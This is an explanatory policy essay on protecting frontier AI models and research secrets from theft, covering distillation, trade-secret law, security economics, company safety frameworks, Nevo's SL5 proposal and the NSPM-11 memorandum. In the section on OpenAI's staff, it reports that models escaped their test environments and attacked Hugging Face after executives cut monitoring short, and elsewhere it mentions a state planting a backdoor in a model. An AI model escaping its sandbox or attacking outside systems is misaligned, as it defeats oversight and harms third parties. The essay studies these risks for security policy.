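OpenAI and others also withhold their models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and show users a summary or nothing. In October 2026, however, the security company Xint said it had found a flaw in the process OpenAI uses to compact long conversations. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which might make distillation cheaper. A company can repair such a flaw,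 but it will still have to sell its models' answers, and rivals can learn from those.

### What departing staff may take

American law protects a trade secret if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out. According to an article by a business lawyer in the National Law Review, nobody may acquire one through theft, bribery, misrepresentation or the breach of a duty of secrecy. The federal statute expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. The law therefore can't help a company once its rivals have honestly found the same method.

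Distillation falls somewhere between lawful reverse engineering and improper acquisition. Studying a product's answers resembles reverse engineering, but opening accounts under false names may count as misrepresentation and also breaks the company's terms of service. Even a victory in an American court might be hard to enforce against a company in China.

A researcher who changes jobs may use his general skill and experience and anything that has been published. He may not take files, and he generally may not use a specific secret even if he has it only in his memory. The line is hard to draw in practice. Suppose he knows that his old employer spent six months on a method that failed. American law can treat this knowledge as a trade secret, but his new employer can hardly order him to propose the method again. If he stays silent or looks doubtful when a colleague suggests it, he has given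 some of the secret away. Livermore made its committee write everything down for this reason.

California makes it easier than most places do for employees to move to a competitor. Its courts do not enforce noncompete agreements, and they will not block a new job merely because the employee would find it hard not to use what he knows. A researcher can therefore leave one company on Friday and begin similar work at another on Monday. The old employer can still sue over particular secrets, as xAI has done.

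This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison with trading firms. Those firms commonly pay departing employees to stay out of the business for months, and by the end of that time much of what they know is out of date. If AI secrets last nine months, a six-month wait would protect most of their value. California law doesn't let a company impose one, though the company can offer researchers money or interesting work to stay. The company also benefits from that law whenever it hires someone from a competitor.

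A National Law Review article warns that AI makes partial thefts more useful. Companies used to gain some safety by ensuring that no single employee knew a whole secret, but a competitor with a few stolen pieces of a program may now be able to have a language model write the rest. If so, compartmentalisation would protect companies less, though the article relies on situations its author's clients have described and gives no measurements. It also points out that a company may lose legal protection for its secrets if employees paste them into a public chatbot, since the company has to show that it made reasonable efforts to keep them secret.

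### Why a bundle is harder to rebuild

The argument that ideas always leak works best for a single large idea, such as the one behind o1, but much progress in AI probably comes from many small improvements. Suppose a company has 50 unpublished findings, each of which makes training 2 per cent more efficient. Together they multiply efficiency by 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, which is close to a year's progress at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. A rival that learns ten of them would train only about 22 per cent more efficiently.

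A launch announcement does not reveal such a bundle, because customers see only that the model is better or cheaper. A departing employee who knows only the findings from his own area cannot reveal all of it either. But if each person who leaves knows a random ten of the 50 findings, five who join the same rival will together know roughly 34, enough to nearly double its efficiency. Some findings may, however, be useless or even harmful without the others, which would make an incomplete collection worth less than this calculation suggests.

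Records of failed experiments are valuable for a similar reason. Suppose a problem has 20 plausible solutions, only one of which works. A rival that tries them in random order will need 10.5 attempts on average. If it already knows that 15 of them fail, it will need only three. DeepSeek published two failures along with its success, which saved its readers some of this work.

The company's code and experiment logs contain all 50 findings, so someone who copies them gets everything at once. A company that cannot stop its staff from talking about general ideas may still be able to protect these files, which nobody can memorise. Limits on access to code may therefore be the most valuable way to protect ideas, although Ding's copying at Google shows that employees can get around them.

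Automated research could change this balance. If AI agents can run thousands of small experiments without much human help, a rival with enough chips may reconstruct a bundle of the leader's ideas in weeks. But the leader's agents would also find new methods faster, so a lead of a few weeks might be worth as much as a lead of several months is now.

### Measuring how long secrets last

To measure how long its important findings stay out of public view, a company could keep a dated list of them, record how many people know each one, and deposit the list, encrypted, with an outside organisation. Every few months, independent researchers would check which findings had appeared in papers, public code or rivals' open models. They would also have to count the findings that had not yet appeared, since an average based only on exposed findings would be too short. The results could still overstate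 how long findings stay out of rivals' hands, because a rival may use a method for a long time before anyone publishes it.

Arbitrary details could help to distinguish copying from rediscovery. Mapmakers used to add streets that did not exist so that they could recognise copies of their maps. An AI company could similarly pick one setting at random from 1,000 values that work equally well. A rival choosing independently would have about a one in 1,000 chance of picking the same value. This would work only for rivals that publish such details, and a careful thief would change them.

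The most informative test would be a version of the Nth Country Experiment for AI. A company could ask teams who have never seen one of its secret methods to reach the same result using public research and a fixed amount of computing power. Some teams would know only the goal. Others would also learn that somebody had succeeded, receive one leaked sentence about the method, or be able to query the finished model. Comparing the teams' times would show how much time a product launch, a leak or distillation would save a rival.

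If the standard deviation of the times were half their average, the company would need about 16 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hint that halves the time. Four groups would need 64 teams, which would take many researchers away from other work. AI agents could do most of the runs if their training data ended before anyone at the company had written about the method. A few human teams would still have to attempt the same problems to check that hints help people about as much as they help agents.

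## Who pays for security, and what only governments can do

An AI company pays for its own guards and security engineers, and its security measures slow its work. If a thief succeeds anyway, the company loses some of its lead, but much of the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with it, such as the victims of an attack planned using the stolen model. Economists call this harm to outsiders an externality, and it gives the company a reason to buy less security than everyone else would want.

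### Why companies buy too little

Suppose a company can spend $1 billion a year to cut its yearly chance of a model theft from 20 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $30 billion. The spending would save the company an average of $600 million a year (15 per cent of $4 billion), which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't spend the money. Including the losses to others, the average saving would be $5.1 billion a year.

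A government could pay the missing $400 million, order the company to spend it, or make the company liable for the harm. Liability would probably work badly. A state that has stolen a model will keep quiet about it, so the victims may never learn where the model came from. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company is worth.

Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

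Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $20 billion, and protecting a model costs $3 billion. Each company that leaves its model unprotected makes a foreign rival more likely to get one, which costs both companies $2 billion apiece. The table shows what they earn, in billions of dollars.

| | B protects its model | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects its model | A 17, B 17 | A 15, B 18 |
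| A does not | A 18, B 15 | A 16, B 16 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by leaving its model unprotected, and the same is true for B. So both leave their models unprotected and end up with $16 billion each, although they would have $17 billion each if both paid for protection. A rule requiring both to protect their models would leave each of them richer, without any subsidy.

The rule would have to cover every company with a comparable model, because a thief needs to steal only one. If three companies each have a 50 per cent chance of losing their model over some period, the chance of at least one theft is 88 per cent. If two of them reduce their risk to 5 per cent and the third does nothing, the chance of at least one theft is still 55 per cent. If all three reduce their risk to 5 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

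### What OpenAI's staff and managers chose

The most public evidence about this choice concerns OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report NDTV published, that some employees began raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They argued to top managers and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people also said that researchers often modified the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they test models, and that nobody regularly checked these changes for security problems.

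*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, gives a more direct example. According to the report, two employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. Although the employees were worried about models escaping rather than being stolen, the executives faced the same trade-off between a release date and a security measure.

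Both reports rely largely on people who lost an argument inside OpenAI, and neither gives the cost of what they wanted. The company told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that it now regularly reviews its internal tools. Another spokesman told The New York Times that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

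The clearest evidence of how much effort OpenAI now puts into security comes from one unnamed source, who said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August 2026. That would take up about 6 per cent of a year's production engineering if they stay for three months, and 25 per cent if they stay for a year.

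After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" in early November. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), the company said it would work with Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had recently got into Anthropic's systems. It also raised its rewards for reporting flaws to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, about 26 times what it paid Hacktron's researchers for reaching its main code repository in July. The timing suggests that publicity can push a company to improve security, though OpenAI may have already planned the sprint.

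None of this measures how much security slows research. The best measurements are of machines. Asad and Grunseid, for example, lost 12 to 19 per cent of training output in confidential mode. Estimates of how much security delays people are usually assumptions, like Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent.

OpenAI could estimate the delay from its own records by comparing teams that got new security rules with teams that didn't. Suppose each group finished 100 experiments per month before the rules took effect, and afterwards the restricted teams finish 90 and the others 105. If the restricted teams would otherwise also have reached 105, the rules reduced their output by about 14 per cent.

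### What the companies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most specific about attackers. Its ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025, aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who attack many targets with ordinary techniques. It does not aim to stop the most sophisticated insiders or states that single out Anthropic. The standard is close to RAND's SL3, although SL3 is meant to deal with insiders too. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on published goals and regular risk reports than on fixed requirements. Outside experts are to review some of these reports.

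Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. Nevo points out that version 2, from February 2025, asked only for SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A model secured to SL2 would be vulnerable to theft by crime syndicates and insiders. The same version recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it, but even SL4 does not cover a state's top-priority operations. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

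OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify any class of attacker that the company must be able to stop. Nevo criticised version 2, from April 2025, because it didn't commit OpenAI to any concrete security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The framework lists types of control, including regular outside audits, but it sets no required level of security for auditors to check against.

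The companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have kept these promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not to prove that those measures would stop a thief.

Outside estimates of companies' security are informal. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, placed its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3. In September 2026 Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown at "a blistering pace" and focused on beating its competitors.

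These estimates are opinions from people who had not tested the systems, and Saxe's firm sells AI security. Still, the estimates are some way below SL4, the first level RAND designed against ordinary state operations. The break-ins of 2026 do not contradict the estimates, but the intruders reached code and messages, so the break-ins are poor evidence about how well weights are protected.

### What a company cannot do for itself

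Companies can do a good deal alone. For example, they don't need a government's permission to tighten controls on what employees can access, which researchers called for after the arrest of Alfozan, the engineer accused of recording meetings at OpenAI (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*).

Only a government can grant the security clearances that a company's staff need to read classified warnings. Nevo wants the government to speed up clearances for key people and to send companies regular and emergency reports on threats. Even cleared staff would not hear everything, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to use themselves.

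Companies also have limited means of checking their employees. Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for changing this. American rules require operators of nuclear power plants to check workers' fingerprints against FBI criminal records and assess them psychologically before letting them into sensitive areas alone. AI companies might need similar exceptions to employment law to run such checks.

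Finally, a company can't tap a suspect's phone, search his home or arrest him. In Alfozan's case, the government searched his personal computer. An employee who receives a threat from abroad also needs somebody to call. Nevo wants clear procedures for this, and perhaps personal protection for anyone who could defeat a system's security alone. A two-person rule would be cheaper than personal protection.

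### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo, whose earlier work at RAND introduced the five security levels, proposes a government programme to make SL5 possible within two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it. Agencies and companies would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later which to use, so the programme itself need not slow anybody's research.

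It has five parts:

- **Software.** The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would help companies audit their code, which can run to billions of lines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite unsafe programs automatically and to prove important ones correct.
- **Hardware.** The government would share its anti-tamper technology and pay for research on secure chips and clusters. Nevo wants these to work in realistic conditions, not only in a laboratory. He also suggests a reserve of critical components, like the national oil reserve.
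- **People.** Agencies would design a screening process for staff with sensitive access and advise companies on limiting what each person can reach.
- **Buildings.** After a feasibility study and small pilot sites, the government would build full-scale SL5 data centres. It would own them, and run them with companies in the way that it runs the national laboratories.
- **Operations.** Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI companies, and attack the most important systems every quarter to test them.

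Nevo gives only one price, "tens of billions" of dollars for the full-scale data centres. A $30 billion programme that made the theft of a dangerous model 10 percentage points less likely would be worth its cost if such a theft did more than $300 billion of harm. Harm on that scale is plausible for a model that can help build biological weapons and much less so for an ordinary chatbot, which is a reason to begin with the cheaper parts of the programme.

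The option of moving a model to a pilot site also does not protect it before the move. Nevo suggests that the sites could take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. By then the weights would have spent months in an ordinary data centre, where a thief might already have copied them.

### What the June 2026 memorandum provides

President Trump adopted a few of these ideas in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. Most of the memorandum concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes protecting frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries as a further aim.

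The memorandum's main provision on theft gives the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The table compares this provision and the memorandum's plans for secure computing with Nevo's proposal.

| Need | Nevo's proposal | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks | Every quarter, with quick repair of critical flaws | Joint exercises, with no set frequency |
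| Vetting | A new screening process, with changes to employment law if necessary | Agencies may assist companies |
| Information on threats | Regular and emergency reports, and faster clearances | Agencies may share intelligence; no mention of clearances |
| Research | Named programmes for chips and software | Joint work that companies can't do alone |
| Data centres | Pilot sites, then government-owned SL5 sites | Help with companies' security, and a plan for high-security computing for the government |
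| Money | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites | No sum, and subject to what Congress provides |

NSPM-11 helps companies with what they lack, but it does little about the incentive problem because it does not require any company to take part or reach a particular security level. The two competitors in the example could both still leave their models unprotected.

The government's computing plan was due by 3 September and the partnerships by 3 October. The president did not require agencies to announce either, and details of a partnership could be secret, so a lack of announcements would not show that agencies had missed the deadlines. The government already had a channel to several companies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the Pentagon had announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on its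 classified networks.

In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. It is the sort of shared intelligence that the memorandum describes, although the agencies might have issued it without the memorandum. In October FBI director Kash Patel called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

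On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists foreign states and criminal organisations among its targets. The task force seems to stem from an executive order of 29 September, not NSPM-11, judging by ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecutors mostly act after a theft, so the task force may deter some thieves but won't make a data centre harder to enter.

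When the department announced Alfozan's arrest in October, it also said that the prosecution supported a presidential national security memorandum on safeguarding American advances in superintelligence, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The article doesn't give the memorandum's number. NSPM-11 is a reasonable guess, because it covers the protection of frontier AI, and MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains that the administration now calls AI "SI", for super intelligence. But the word superintelligence does not appear in NSPM-11, so the department may have meant a later memorandum. It did not mean the memorandum that set up the task force, because the attorney general wrote that one.

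### More state control over private companies

A company that depends on the government for vetting and intelligence gives officials a way to put pressure on it. The government has already put pressure on one AI company. After Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the Pentagon using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

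NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that suppliers must not be able to switch off or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. Nguyen thinks the central question is still who decides what the government may do with a model: the company, the president, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. The civil liberties group EPIC is more hostile in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of supporting constitutional rights only in words.

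Supporters can reply that the security partnerships are voluntary, and that a foreign state with stolen weights would respect no limits. But a company may find it hard to leave a voluntary partnership once its staff and buildings depend on government approval. Congress could reduce the danger by separating decisions about security help from decisions about contracts. An agency could then withhold vetting or intelligence only for security reasons, not because a company had refused a contract, and the company would have a right of appeal.

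### The loss of foreign staff

US security clearances normally go only to citizens. If everyone who worked on a frontier model needed one, companies would lose many of their best researchers. Suspicion could also drive away researchers the rules would allow to stay.

The Justice Department has tried a similar campaign before, the China Initiative, which began in Trump's first term and set out to fight Chinese theft of intellectual property. According to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying*, the Biden administration closed it amid concerns that it involved ethnic profiling and treated scientific collaboration as a crime. Some federal judges have worried that the evidence in court did not support the government's claims of espionage.

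Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor for the San Francisco area, treats involvement by a country such as China or Iran as a "plus factor" when he decides whether to bring charges. He told a judge who asked about discrimination that his office would never target people for their nationality or ethnicity. That assurance doesn't cover companies' own decisions about whom to hire and trust.

The harm from requiring security clearances depends on how many people need one. A company with 5,000 employees might need 20 cleared people to receive intelligence and turn it into instructions the others can follow. It could fill those posts without dismissing anyone. A government-owned data centre that admits only cleared staff would exclude far more people, unless foreign researchers could use its models from outside through a restricted interface.

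### Less scrutiny and fewer whistleblowers

Outsiders have found many of the known weaknesses at AI companies. The researchers who spoke to The New York Times had found ways to see employees' messages and OpenAI's internal code, and said the company at first ignored their reports. If the systems became secret, outsiders could no longer test them lawfully, and the public would hear less about security and the models.

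The government could keep its intelligence secret without classifying the whole company. Outsiders could then keep earning rewards for testing the public systems, while cleared inspectors examined the rest. This works only if somebody publishes the inspectors' conclusions, since customers and voters could not learn from a secret inspection whether the protection was good.

Whistleblowers are harder to protect. Both the Reuters and the New York Times reports depend on employees who spoke without permission. An employee who tells a reporter about a company's weak passwords may lose their job, but one who passes on classified information can go to prison. Classification would probably make employees more cautious even about facts that were not secret, because they could not be sure which facts were classified.

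Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can already take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. A law could give AI staff the same route as soon as their work became classified. SB 53 protects some of them when they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but a state law can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets. The official route works only if somebody acts on the complaint. OpenAI employees took their concerns to top managers and the board, and went to reporters years later.

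### What an audit or test attack should publish

An ordinary audit checks whether a company has the controls it claims to have. A test attack checks whether they work. Either would be much more useful to outsiders if the report contained the same few facts each time. This is an imaginary example:

> In spring 2027, 20 testers with six months and $2 million started from an ordinary engineer's account. They copied the dummy code on day 9 and a one-page dummy secret on day 11, but did not reach the dummy weights. The company noticed them on day 14. It has since repaired four of the five flaws they used.

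A reader could place this attack on RAND's scale between a crime syndicate and an ordinary state operation. The example also gives separate results for weights, code and ideas, which a single grade would not show. It does not describe how the testers got in, so the company could publish it as soon as it had fixed the vulnerabilities, or after a set period if it had not.

The report should also list what the testers were not allowed to attack. A company might exclude its suppliers, its executives' phones or a building it rents, but a thief would not respect those limits. The report should state what share of the company's copies of the weights the test covered, and list any exceptions to the rules that managers granted during the previous year.

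Readers of the test results would need to know who chose and paid the testers. If the company did both, it could drop a firm whose findings embarrassed it. A government agency that ran the attack might be a customer of the company, or might want to keep some flaws secret for its own use. A public body could choose the testers from an approved list and charge all the companies a fee, which would also spread the cost.

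One failed test attack would not prove much about a company's security. Even if the government ran a test attack every quarter for three years and failed all 12 times, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Testers can learn more from each exercise by starting some teams outside the company and others past the first barriers, then reporting which barriers stopped each team.

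Companies should end each report with what the repairs cost, how many engineers worked on them and how much research slowed. If they published these figures, governments could see which measures a company can afford and which need public money.
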